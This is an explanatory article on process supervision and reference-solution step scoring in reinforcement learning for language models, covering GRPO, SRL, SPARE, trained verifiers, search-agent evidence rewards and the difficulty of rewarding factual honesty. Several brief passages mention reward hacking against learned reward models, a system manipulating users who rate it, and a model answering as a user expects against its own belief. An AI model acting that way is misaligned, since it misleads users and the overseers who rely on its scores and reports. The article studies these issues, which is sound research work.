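# Process supervision with reference solutions, and its limits for training factual honesty

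## Process supervision, reference solutions and factual honesty: the basic ideas

Process supervision trains a language model by scoring each step of its work separately. Outcome supervision, the more common alternative, scores only the final result. Both usually provide the scores for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a score, and changes so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers tested process supervision for language models mainly on school and competition mathematics, where someone can write a correct solution in advance and a scorer can compare the model's steps with it. Making a model honest about facts is harder because nobody can write such a solution for most open factual questions.

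### How a reward changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy. It takes the text so far and assigns probabilities to what comes next. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer, and the reward is its numerical score. A reward of 1 gives little guidance by itself, because the policy may solve that problem nearly every time. The reward has to be compared with those the policy's attempts at the same problem usually receive.

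Algorithms differ in how they estimate "usual". The widely used Proximal Policy Optimization trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped that network and took the average over a group of attempts instead. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples $G$ rollouts for one prompt, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives rollout $i$ the group advantage

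$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a policy attempts a problem 16 times, and 4 attempts earn 1 while 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. Two brakes keep this from running away. One limits how much a single update can gain by moving a probability. The other is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself. (The literature calls that copy the "reference model". It has nothing to do with a reference solution.)

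If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the rewards give the policy nothing to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on problems the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If only 1 of the 16 attempts is right, its advantage is +3.87. Because attempts are compared only within their group, training still makes the best of 16 bad attempts more likely.

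### A right answer with a wrong step

Take the equation $2x + 3 = 7$, and suppose the policy writes:

1. Subtract 3 from both sides: $2x = 4$.
2. Subtract 2 from both sides: $x = 2$.

The answer is correct, but step 2 is wrong because subtracting 2 from $2x$ leaves $2x - 2$. The policy should have divided by 2. It still reached the right answer because $4 - 2$ happens to equal $4 / 2$.

An outcome reward checks only the final answer, so this rollout earns the full 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a process reward as a sum $\sum_t r_t$ with one term for each step, and here it would give 1 for the first step and 0 for the second. Under outcome supervision, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of the rollout, so the bad subtraction becomes more likely along with everything else. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, which normalises the step scores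 across all the steps of all the rollouts in the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and later steps. In the example, the low score for step 2 therefore also lowers the advantage of tokens in step 1, while tokens in step 2 get no credit for step 1.

Outcome rewards may still correct the same bad habit. On $2x + 3 = 9$ it gives 4 instead of 3, so over enough problems the wrong answers should train it away. This works to the extent that bad steps lead to wrong answers. It works less well on long problems, where the final number doesn't show which of forty steps went wrong. Process supervision does score each step, but it takes more work. A program can easily compare two numbers, while scoring a step requires someone or something that understands it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that badly specified process rewards are easier for a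 policy to exploit.

### What the scorer knows

A reference solution is a worked solution that the trainers accept as correct and use to score the policy's steps. For the equation above, it would be "subtract 3, divide by 2, $x = 2$". Only the scorer has access to it, which makes it privileged information, a term that goes back to Vapnik and Vashist in 2009. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines the term as any signal available in training but not at test time, including task-specific guidance and hindsight about the model's own failures. The policy trains without the reference because it won't have one in use, and because it might learn to copy the solution if it could read it.

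The simplest reference is a final answer, such as "$x = 2$", which lets a scorer check the result but not the steps. A worked solution also includes the derivation, so a scorer can find where an attempt first goes wrong. But it shows only one route, and a policy that began by dividing both sides by 2, to get $x + 1.5 = 3.5$, would be correct without matching any of its lines. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "each operation applies to the whole of both sides" and "the answer satisfies the original equation". It can accommodate any route, as well as tasks with no single correct answer, but its author may leave out criteria that matter.

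A fuller reference may not always teach a model more. Some evidence for this comes from on-policy self-distillation, a neighbouring method in which a copy of the model that sees the solution (the teacher) supervises, token by token, a copy that does not (the student). *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a long reasoning trace to the solution did not necessarily improve training. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), a full trace added two points for one model, SmolLM3, over the same training with no reference. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that privileged information, which only the teacher sees, is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it will have at test time, and harmful if the student must presuppose or memorise it. These results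 concern imitation of a teacher, so they are only a caution for step scoring.

### Where the method came from

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. It measured the share of wrong final answers and what it called trace error, the share of problems with a right final answer in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

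One model learned to imitate the worked solutions. A second, outcome-trained model learned only from which of its own attempts reached the right answer, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. Their final-answer errors were close, at 22.3% and 23.5%, although the second model needed only one to four tokens of labelling per question, compared with hundreds for the first. But the second model's reasoning was wrong more often, with a trace error of 19.8% compared with 11.4%. In one case, it reached the right number of face masks using the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

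The best system in the study cut final-answer error from 16.8%, the previous best, to 12.7%, and trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. It used no step labels. It first learned to imitate the worked solutions, then trained against a reward model (a model that learns to predict scores) whose labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. The version with human step labels reached 12.9% and 3.8%, but the raters disagreed too much for that difference to be meaningful. The outcome-trained reward model agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of steps) than with the labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a sound step is simpler than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can help to earn a good rating. A system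 might manipulate the users who report how satisfied they are, for example.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the harder MATH dataset and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as positive, negative or neutral. Uesato and colleagues had shown their annotators the reference solution, but Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, showed theirs only the final answer, to avoid biasing them towards one way of solving the problem. They then trained a reward model on these labels. For each of 500 held-out problems, it chose one of 1,860 attempts by a model built on GPT-4, and 78.2% of its choices were correct. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 attempts, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

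Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to scale. They say the two methods perform about equally with few step labels, but process supervision does better with many. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is about picking the best of many finished attempts. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), that it was unknown how broadly the results would generalise beyond mathematics.

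Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have since mostly trained on outcome rewards. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on these alone. The best-known example is R1-Zero, from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rewarded it for correct final answers and the required format, with no constraint on the content of its reasoning, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek left out learned reward models, whether for steps or for outcomes, because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training, in which the policy raises its score without doing the work better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), similarly finds that step-level reward models often do better at selecting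 among attempts, but that their advantage is less clear when a policy trains against them. A reference solution may help, since it gives a judge (a language model that assigns scores) something fixed to compare each step with.

### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

An answer to a factual question can be "right" in several senses that can be ignored when scoring mathematics. Factual accuracy means that what the model says is true. Factual honesty means that what the model says matches what it represents as true, including how sure it is. What the model represents as true is information inside it, which researchers have to infer, for instance by asking the same question in many forms. Calibration means that the model's stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true, so measuring it takes many statements.

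A model might pick up from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it then answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital, it makes a sincere error, meaning that the answer is inaccurate but honest.

Now suppose someone asks the model when a small-town bridge opened. It has only a vague leaning towards the 1930s, but it answers that the bridge certainly opened in 1934, which happens to be correct. The date is accurate, but the answer is dishonest because it expresses a certainty the model doesn't have. A calibration measure wouldn't detect this from one lucky answer either, though it would from a hundred such guesses, because most of them would be wrong.

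Finally, suppose the user who asks about Australia has hinted that he expects to hear Canberra, so the model answers "Canberra" even though it still represents Sydney as the capital. The answer is accurate but dishonest, because the model represents it as false.

An answer key gives these three replies 0, 1 and 1, which penalises the only honest one. The key measures accuracy correctly, and training on it may well change the model's internal answer from Sydney to Canberra too. But a rising score cannot show whether the model has become more honest.

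Step scores do not obviously close the gap. A scorer could find the bad subtraction in the algebra problem because it was written down. In the bridge example, the problem is a mismatch between the written certainty and the model's internal state, and a scorer who reads only the text sees a correct date. Uesato and colleagues similarly warned that, in their own method, a written chain of reasoning does not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network.

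Calibration is easier to reward than honesty, at least where answers can be checked, but a calibrated model can still be dishonest. A model that attaches "60% sure" to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated overall. Yet it may be able to distinguish its reliable answers from its guesses without reporting the difference.

All of this assumes that an answer key exists. For $2x + 3 = 7$, the key can be complete, because there is one answer and the rules of algebra determine whether any step is valid, including steps not in the reference solution. But a good answer to why the Hanseatic League declined might contain thirty separate claims, and no document lists every true statement on the subject. If a claim is missing from the scorer's sources, marking it wrong may penalize the model for knowing something, and accepting it may reward fabrication. This raises the questions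 of what can replace the key and whether a model that has learned to be honest where answers can be checked will stay honest where they cannot.

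## Scoring each step against a reference solution

To score each step against a worked solution, a trainer has to make four decisions: where the reference comes from, where one step ends and the next begins, whether the policy continues the expert's partial solution or its own, and how a scorer compares a step with the reference. The comparison causes the most trouble. A scorer may penalise a valid step because it differs from the reference, or pass a wrong step because it looks similar, and a method that makes fewer mistakes of one kind often makes more of the other.

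### Preparing the reference

The easiest references to obtain are solutions that already exist. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) reused the worked solutions in GSM8K and MATH. If there are no existing solutions, a stronger model can write them. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek R1. The method assumes that each solution reaches the right answer, though individual lines may still be wrong. Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that their step labels depend on the quality of the references, and they tested only clean ones.

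To divide each solution into steps, Deng and colleagues at Google Cloud and UCLA had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite it as a numbered list. Each item has a short title, such as "Isolate x", followed by the equations for that step. They told Gemini to follow the original solution rather than solve the problem itself, and they discarded any result that didn't fit the format. Software tasks are easier to divide, because an agent (a model that acts through tools) works by sending commands to a computer, and each command can count as a step. Deng and colleagues obtained 134,000 training examples from 5,000 programming sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which had ended in a verified fix.

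If one step covers half the derivation, its score can't show where in that half the mistake lies. If each step covers a single symbol, the policy can earn nearly full marks by copying what the previous line makes obvious.

The designer also has to choose whether the policy continues the expert's partial solution or its own. If it always continues the expert's, every attempt at step 4 begins from the same three correct steps, and the scorer knows which part of the reference to compare it with. But the policy never has to recover from its own mistakes, as it will when it works alone. If it continues its own solution, the scorer first has to match the policy's steps to the reference steps. The policy may have merged two steps, changed their order or taken another route. It may also have made an early mistake and then reasoned correctly from it, and the designer has to decide whether those later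 steps count as wrong.

### Matching the expert's text

A policy learns nothing from outcome rewards on a problem it never solves. Deng and colleagues designed Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL) for such problems. The policy always continues the expert's partial solution, and a simple program measures how closely the policy's next step resembles the expert's.

A solution with $N$ steps yields $N - 1$ training prompts. Prompt $k$ contains the problem and the expert's first $k - 1$ steps, and the policy has to write step $k$. A five-step solution therefore yields four prompts, the first with only the problem and the fourth with the problem and three expert steps. The fifth step is never a target. Deng and colleagues also found that it helped to include the title of the step the policy had to write, such as "Coprime Pairs", so that it only had to fill in the mathematics. The prompts therefore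 reveal much of the reference during training, and only the content of the current step and everything after it stay hidden from the policy.

The policy first reasons in a marked-off section, for as long as it likes, and then writes the single next step. The scorer ignores the reasoning, which leaves the policy free to reach the step in its own way. It gives the step a similarity score

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

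where $T$ is the combined length of the policy's step and the expert's step, and $M$ is the number of elements that match. To find the matches, SRL uses a standard Python tool, `difflib.SequenceMatcher`. It looks for the longest unbroken run that occurs in both texts, then does the same with whatever lies to the left of that run and to the right, and continues until nothing matches. $M$ is the total length of these runs. Identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0. If the response breaks the required format, the reward is −1.

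Suppose the elements are characters, counting spaces, and the expert's step is "x = 12". The policy writes "x = 13", which is wrong. Both texts are six characters long, so $T = 12$. The first five characters match, so $M = 5$ and the score is 10/12, or 0.83. If the policy instead writes "12 = x", which is correct, the longest shared run is the equals sign with a space on either side, three characters long. The program then compares "x" with "12" on the left and "12" with "x" on the right, and finds no more matches. So $M = 3$ and the score is 6/12, or 0.50. The wrong answer also scores higher than "x=12", which differs from the reference only in its spacing and scores 0.80.

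SRL trains with GRPO on eight attempts per prompt. If four of them are "x = 13" and four are "12 = x", the mean score is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.17. The wrong attempts get an advantage of +1 and the right ones get −1, so the update makes the mistake more likely. An attempt of "x = 12" would get the highest score, 1.0, but the group may not contain one.

Valid alternative routes also score poorly. If the expert begins solving $2x + 3 = 7$ by writing "2x = 4", a policy that divides by 2 first and writes "x + 1.5 = 3.5" scores 0.42, while the false "2x = 5" scores 0.83. Showing the policy the next step's title probably reduces this problem, since a title like "Subtract 3 from both sides" reveals the expert's route, but it doesn't help with wrong details. In a 200-character step, changing one digit lowers the score only from 1 to 0.995, even though the step's correctness may depend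 entirely on that digit.

The score takes almost no compute, needs no judge, and gives partial credit on problems where outcome rewards would all be zero. Deng and colleagues drop prompts on which all the attempts score about the same. They report that SRL did better on average than imitation or outcome rewards alone, so resemblance to the expert must carry useful information across many steps, even though it gives some individual steps the wrong score. They also note that SRL needs a policy that can already follow instructions well enough to earn some reward, and solutions that divide cleanly into steps. They leave other similarity functions to future work.

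### Grading with the reference in view

A language model can recognise that "12 = x" and "x = 12" mean the same thing. In SPARE, Rizvi and colleagues have a judge compare the reference with a complete attempt that the policy wrote without help. The judge receives the question, the reference and the attempt, all with numbered lines, and instructions to grade like a teacher. In one pass, it lists for each step of the attempt the relevant lines of the question, the matching steps of the reference, and any other steps of the attempt it had to consider. It also writes a short explanation for each step, names the type of error if there is one, and labels the step correct or incorrect.

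The matching doesn't have to be one to one. Suppose one reference step is 10 − 4 = 6, the number of sweets Jake has left, and the next is 6 + 6 = 12, his total after buying more. If an attempt combines them as 10 + 6 − 4 = 12, the judge can compare that line with both reference steps. About 20% of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues labelled by hand needed this kind of comparison. On 30 GSM8K examples, SPARE agreed with the human labels 87.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% for an older method that matched each step with a single reference step. On 56 examples from the harder MATH dataset, SPARE's agreement was 76.2%. A stronger judge would probably do better, since the one used here was Llama 3 8B, a small model.

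The instructions don't make clear how to grade a valid step that has no counterpart in the reference. Rizvi and colleagues write that SPARE allows for different wording without penalising valid alternative paths. But they instruct the judge to mark a step incorrect if it "doesn't match or is factually incorrect", and their list of error types includes "no step match". In their hand-labelled examples, the judge still accepted more than 80% of the correct steps. That figure may overstate how well it handles unusual solutions, because the attempts it graded for training came from a model that had just learned to imitate the reference solutions.

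The bigger problem seems to be that the judge misses errors. When it called a step incorrect, it was right more than 80% of the time, but it passed many incorrect steps. One problem asked for the 100th decimal digit of 6/7, whose digits repeat as 857142. The attempt gave the sixth digit as 0, and the judge marked this correct even though the reference solution listed the digits. Another problem involved four friends, two of whom cook. The reference counted "four ways to choose the first cook", while the attempt counted four choices for who cooks and three for who cleans. The judge passed the step because it also mentioned four choices. Sometimes the judge stopped early, for example after the third of five steps.

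Rizvi and colleagues used these labels to train reward models that score steps without seeing a reference. They tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. On its MATH problems, the reward model built on Llama 3 8B accepted 91.6% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 6.1% of the flawed ones. The one built on the smaller Qwen2.5 3B scored 89.2% and 16.0%. A 7B model trained on OpenAI's human step labels scored 90.1% and 48.0%, but it also had a different base model and about six times as much training data, so the judge's leniency can't explain the whole gap.

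The SPARE reward model was slightly better than one trained only on final answers at choosing among finished attempts. When each model was used to weight a vote over 20 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 24.1% with SPARE and 23.8% with the other model.

### Learning to verify without the reference

A judge that needs a reference solution is useful during training, but nobody has a reference for a new problem. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) treats this limitation as one a model can learn to overcome. It starts from the fact that a flaw in a plausible solution is easier to find with a correct solution alongside it, because the judge can compare two texts instead of solving the problem.

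The method applies on-policy self-distillation to checking, with Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. Both read an attempt at a problem, then give a verdict on the whole attempt and written feedback on its errors, but only the teacher sees the reference solution. The student learns to match the teacher on feedback the student itself has written. Training also rewards the student when its verdict agrees with whether the final answer is right. After training, the student works without references. The method doesn't score each step, so anyone who wanted step rewards would have to adapt it.

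Wu and Raghunathan tested the student, now a trained verifier, in a loop. A generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or sends back feedback, and the generator revises, for up to 20 rounds. They used mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts, and a harder set that it had never solved. With the trained verifier, the loop solved 27.4% of the first set and 5.5% of the second. With Qwen3-8B as an untrained verifier, it solved 20.6% of the first set. Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, solved 17.8% of the first set and 2.7% of the second without verification. The gains on science questions were larger. On the questions that the generator almost never solved, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with the trained one.

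Part of the improvement came from the feedback itself. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones, feedback from the untrained model added 5.2 percentage points on the easier mathematics set compared with a message saying only that the solution appeared incorrect. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2. The way the student learned also mattered, as imitating the teacher's feedback produced no gain. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that when the student has to write its own feedback, it soon departs from the teacher's text and encounters situations it never saw in training. A policy trained only to continue an expert's solution could have the same problem.

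They also trained the generator inside the loop, rewarding only a correct final answer, which let them compare several uses of a reference. The table shows the share of problems solved at the first attempt and after 20 rounds of revision, with both sets combined.

| How the generator trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing the first half of the reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
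| Feedback from itself, with no reference | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Training the verifier with the reference worked better than having the generator continue the reference. But training on the generator's own feedback, without a reference, accounted for 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained at the first attempt. The reference made more difference after many rounds. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the approach extends to other tasks that are hard to check unaided but easier with a reference.

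### Crediting evidence in a search

A search agent answers a question by sending queries and reading web pages, often over dozens of turns. A query is hard to judge by itself, because a sensible query may find nothing. A scorer can instead check whether each turn found a fact that the answer depends on, so the reference is a list of facts rather than a sequence of steps.

Such lists sometimes exist already, because researchers often generate training questions by following a chain of facts from one entity to another and then disguising the names. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao et al., 2026) keeps those facts as evidence claims. One example question asks which academic journal published some research, and describes the research through a concert tour that visited the same continent. Its seven claims include "The Carpe Diem Tour visited Africa" and "Ken Walibora published research in *Research in African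 Literatures*".

After a rollout, a judge reads the claims and the material the agent retrieved, and finds the earliest passage that explicitly supports each claim. If a turn is the first to retrieve support for two of the seven claims, it earns 2/7. Finding the same fact again earns nothing, so the agent can't raise its step rewards by repeating a successful search. The judge checks only what the agent retrieved, not the facts it states in its answer.

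Luo and colleagues compare each turn with others that started from exactly the same set of known claims, because an agent that has found nothing yet is in a different position from one that already has four claims. If there are too few of these turns, they use turns that started with the same number of claims, and failing that, all turns on the same question. The comparison also counts what the agent finds in later turns, with each turn weighted 5% less than the one before. They add half of the resulting step advantage to the ordinary group advantage for the final answer.

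Compared with GRPO on outcomes alone, this raised average accuracy on five search benchmarks by about 5 points for a 4B model and 3.6 for a 30B model. The 4B model improved most on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, from 34.8% to 45.9%. With the step advantage at full weight, its GAIA score fell to 37.2%. Luo and colleagues suspect that too much emphasis on collecting evidence interferes with putting an answer together. They also checked the judge by hand on 67 claims from ten rollouts. For six of them, it was wrong about whether the evidence supported the claim. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

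The list still favours one route. An agent could skip the concert tour, search directly for articles on African literature with "polyphony" in the title, and find the journal after supporting perhaps three of the seven claims. This seems to happen often. Median coverage (the share of listed claims that the agent's evidence supported) was 42% among rollouts that reached the correct answer and 26% among those that failed. Some of the missing claims may be facts the model had already learned, or the judge may have overlooked evidence for them. Either way, a typical successful rollout earned less than half of the available step reward. The outcome reward still rewards the correct answer, which is a good reason to keep it.

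Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ABSeeker*, start with less. They have only the question and its verified answer, and they give both to a model that searches the web for the facts connecting them. For a question whose answer was the skincare brand CeraVe, it recovered six clues, among them that L'Oréal acquired the brand and that L'Oréal's founder, Eugène Schueller, graduated in 1904. A judge then scores every turn of a rollout against these clues. Each turn starts at 1.0, and the judge adjusts it as follows:

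| What the agent does in the turn | Change |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the correct answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

The total can't go below 0 or above 2. In the CeraVe rollout, the model verified two clues in one turn, which scored the maximum of 2.0. In a later turn, it abandoned the evidence for CeraVe and went back to a wrong candidate, and that turn scored 0.2. Unlike EG-GRPO's scoring, this rubric has no rule that a clue counts only once.

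Step scores can identify good turns in failed rollouts and bad turns in successful ones. Over 8,500 rollouts, Lu and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the turns in failed rollouts scored above 1.0, and about 4% of those in successful rollouts scored below it. An outcome reward would have penalised the first group and reinforced the second. A 4B model trained by reinforcement learning with step scores reached 37.3% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts with short answers, compared with 33.5% when the same starting model was trained with outcome rewards.

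An agent that takes another route gets the starting score of 1.0 for each reasonable turn, so it isn't marked wrong. But if the other attempts in its group collect clues, its 1.0 is below average. Lu and colleagues assume that a question and its answer define a single valid path of evidence. That may be fair for puzzles built to have one answer, but it is less plausible for more open questions. They report no human check of the judge's scores, so we don't know how often the judge misreads a turn.

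### When only the final answer exists

The usual way to label steps without a worked solution is to take an attempt up to a given step, have a model finish it several times, and count how often the result is correct. If none of the continuations reaches the right answer, the step was probably bad. Rizvi and colleagues reimplemented a well-known version, Math-Shepherd, and found that its labels were about as accurate as SPARE's, at 87.3% on GSM8K and 76.4% on MATH. But it used 10,569 tokens on average where SPARE used 4,591, and took 40.5 seconds instead of 15.5.

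The two methods made opposite mistakes. The sampled continuations caught most of the incorrect steps but also marked more of the correct ones as wrong, because a step can be valid and still leave a problem that the model is too weak to finish. An incorrect step can also pass. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that a step isn't correct just because the model can reach the right answer from it. The model may correct the error later, or a second mistake may cancel the first. Unlike a reference, though, labels from sampled continuations don't favour any particular route. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since each tends to catch what the other misses.

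Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, needs no step labels for training. A model reads a problem and someone's attempt at it, reasons about the attempt, labels each step valid or invalid, and finally predicts whether the whole attempt is correct. Its reward is 1 if this prediction is right and 0 if it isn't, regardless of how it labelled the steps. But GRPO applies the reward to the whole response, so if checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, training reinforces the careful checking too.

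They support this with an inequality from information theory. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true labels of the steps, $Z$ the reasoning the model writes, and $R$ what it has already represented internally before it starts writing. $P_e$ is how often its prediction is wrong. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the written reasoning contains about the steps. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is how uncertain the outcome is before the model reasons, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty left by its wrong predictions, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is how uncertain the outcome would remain if we knew which steps were valid. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely before the model reasons (1 bit), its predictions are wrong 11% of the time (0.5 bits), and the steps fully determine the outcome (0 bits). Then the reasoning must contain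 at least 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits of information about the steps.

That guarantee is limited. The outcome is either correct or incorrect, so the right side of the inequality can never exceed one bit, however many steps there are. Reasoning that established only that there was a mistake somewhere would satisfy the inequality. It therefore can't explain how a model learns to find the wrong step, and the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

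That evidence is strong for mathematics. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 3,200 attempts for which they knew only whether the outcome was correct, and its ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at recognising sound ones, so a model can't do well by passing every solution. A related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, improved from 63.8 to 77.7. Training it with a method based on sampled continuations instead gave 61.7, slightly below its original score.

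The gains were smaller for agents. On a benchmark of tool-using rollouts, accuracy in finding the first bad step rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. An 8B model improved on average but got worse at multi-step factual questions, falling from 56.8% to 53.6%. The inequality suggests a possible reason. An agent can often recover from a bad action, which makes its steps less predictive of the outcome. The same problem can occur in mathematics. If an attempt at $2x + 3 = 7$ reaches the correct answer, $x = 2$, through a bad subtraction, a TIPS model that detects the mistake and therefore predicts that the answer will be wrong gets no reward.

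### Comparing the methods

The scoring methods a designer can use depend mainly on what reference is available. The choice among them then depends on which mistake would do more harm in the task.

| Method | Reference needed | Cost of scoring | Valid alternatives wrongly penalised | Errors wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching: Deng and colleagues | Worked solution, divided into steps | Almost none | Often, even for a change of order or spacing | Often, if the text is close to the reference |
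| Judge with the reference: Rizvi and colleagues | Worked solution | One judge pass per attempt | Fewer than 20% of correct steps in a small hand-labelled sample | The more common mistake |
| Trained verifier: Wu and Raghunathan | Worked solutions while the verifier trains, none afterwards | Training the verifier, then one pass per round | Not measured separately | Fewer than with an untrained verifier |
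| Evidence claims: Luo and colleagues | List of facts from building the question | One judge pass per rollout | Other routes earn less step reward | Bad reasoning costs nothing until the final answer |
| Recovered clues: Lu and colleagues | Final answer | A web search per question and a judge call per turn | Other routes get a neutral score, which may be below average | Unknown, with no human check |
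| Sampled continuations | Final answer | Several continuations per step | When the model can't finish from a valid step | When the model recovers from a bad step |
| Labels induced from outcomes: Fan and colleagues | Whether each training attempt was correct | Training the verifier, then one pass per attempt | No fixed route, but some valid steps may still fail | Most likely when a bad step doesn't spoil the outcome |

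## Training on step scores and judging what was learned

Suppose a policy attempts a hard problem four times and never reaches the right answer. All four outcome rewards are 0, so every group advantage is zero and the policy gets no training signal from them. A scorer that compares the steps with a reference solution might instead give the attempts 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then makes the best of the failed attempts more likely and the worst less likely, which may bring the policy close enough to solve the problem later.

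The same calculation shows a weakness. Scores of 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42 produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A difference of 0.01 may come from a comma, yet it moves the policy as much as a difference of 0.2. Step scores nearly always give the policy something to learn from, but sometimes it is only a trivial difference between solutions.

### How far back an outcome can reach

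Step scores may also help when some attempts succeed, because one result at the end of a long solution carries little information about the early steps. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how little. In this model, each step blurs the difference between a good and a bad start. A later step may repair an early mistake or spoil good early work, so the final results come to look alike. If each step preserves a fraction $\eta$ of the signal, then in a solution of $H$ steps only about $\eta^{H-t}$ of the signal from step $t$ reaches the outcome. With $n$ attempts and an initial signal of strength $\Delta^2$, outcomes can identify a bad step only if it lies within roughly

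$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps of the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. One of the examples is a semiconductor factory with 50 processing stages, 10,000 test wafers, $\eta = 0.85$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. The horizon is about 47 stages, so testing the finished wafers can't reveal a fault in the first few, and the factory needs at least one check along the way. Ten times as many wafers would extend the horizon by only 14 stages.

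Sampling more attempts at the same problem has limited benefit because attempts by one policy tend to fail in the same way. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts provides at most as much information as ten independent ones. Checking steps at intervals works better, because the signal decays from step to step and each check restarts that decay. If every step weakens the signal equally, the best schedule spaces the checks evenly, so a designer with a limited budget for step labels needn't label every step.

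Emadi also warns against simply adding up step scores. A policy that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time scores 99 out of 100 on average, but it gets all 100 steps right only 37% of the time. If a proof needs every step, a policy trained on the sum may learn to produce proofs that are only nearly right. Emadi suggests starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and gradually shifting to a reward for complete correctness.

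The formula is difficult to use because someone has to estimate $\eta$ for a particular model and task. R1-Zero's success with outcome rewards alone also suggests that long solutions don't always need step labels. If an early mistake has almost no effect on the outcome, leaving it uncorrected reduces accuracy very little. It does more harm when the steps themselves matter, for example when each one is a factual statement that somebody will read.

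### An experiment with a thousand hard problems

Deng and colleagues compared SRL, which scores each step by its textual similarity to an expert's, with several other ways of using the same data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the roughly 1,000 problems in s1K-1.1, setting aside 60 to choose the best version of each model. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25) and on Minerva Math.

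| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitating DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 16.6 |
| Outcome rewards | 24.5 |
| Outcome rewards, starting partway through the expert's solution | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| SRL, then outcome rewards | 28.3 |

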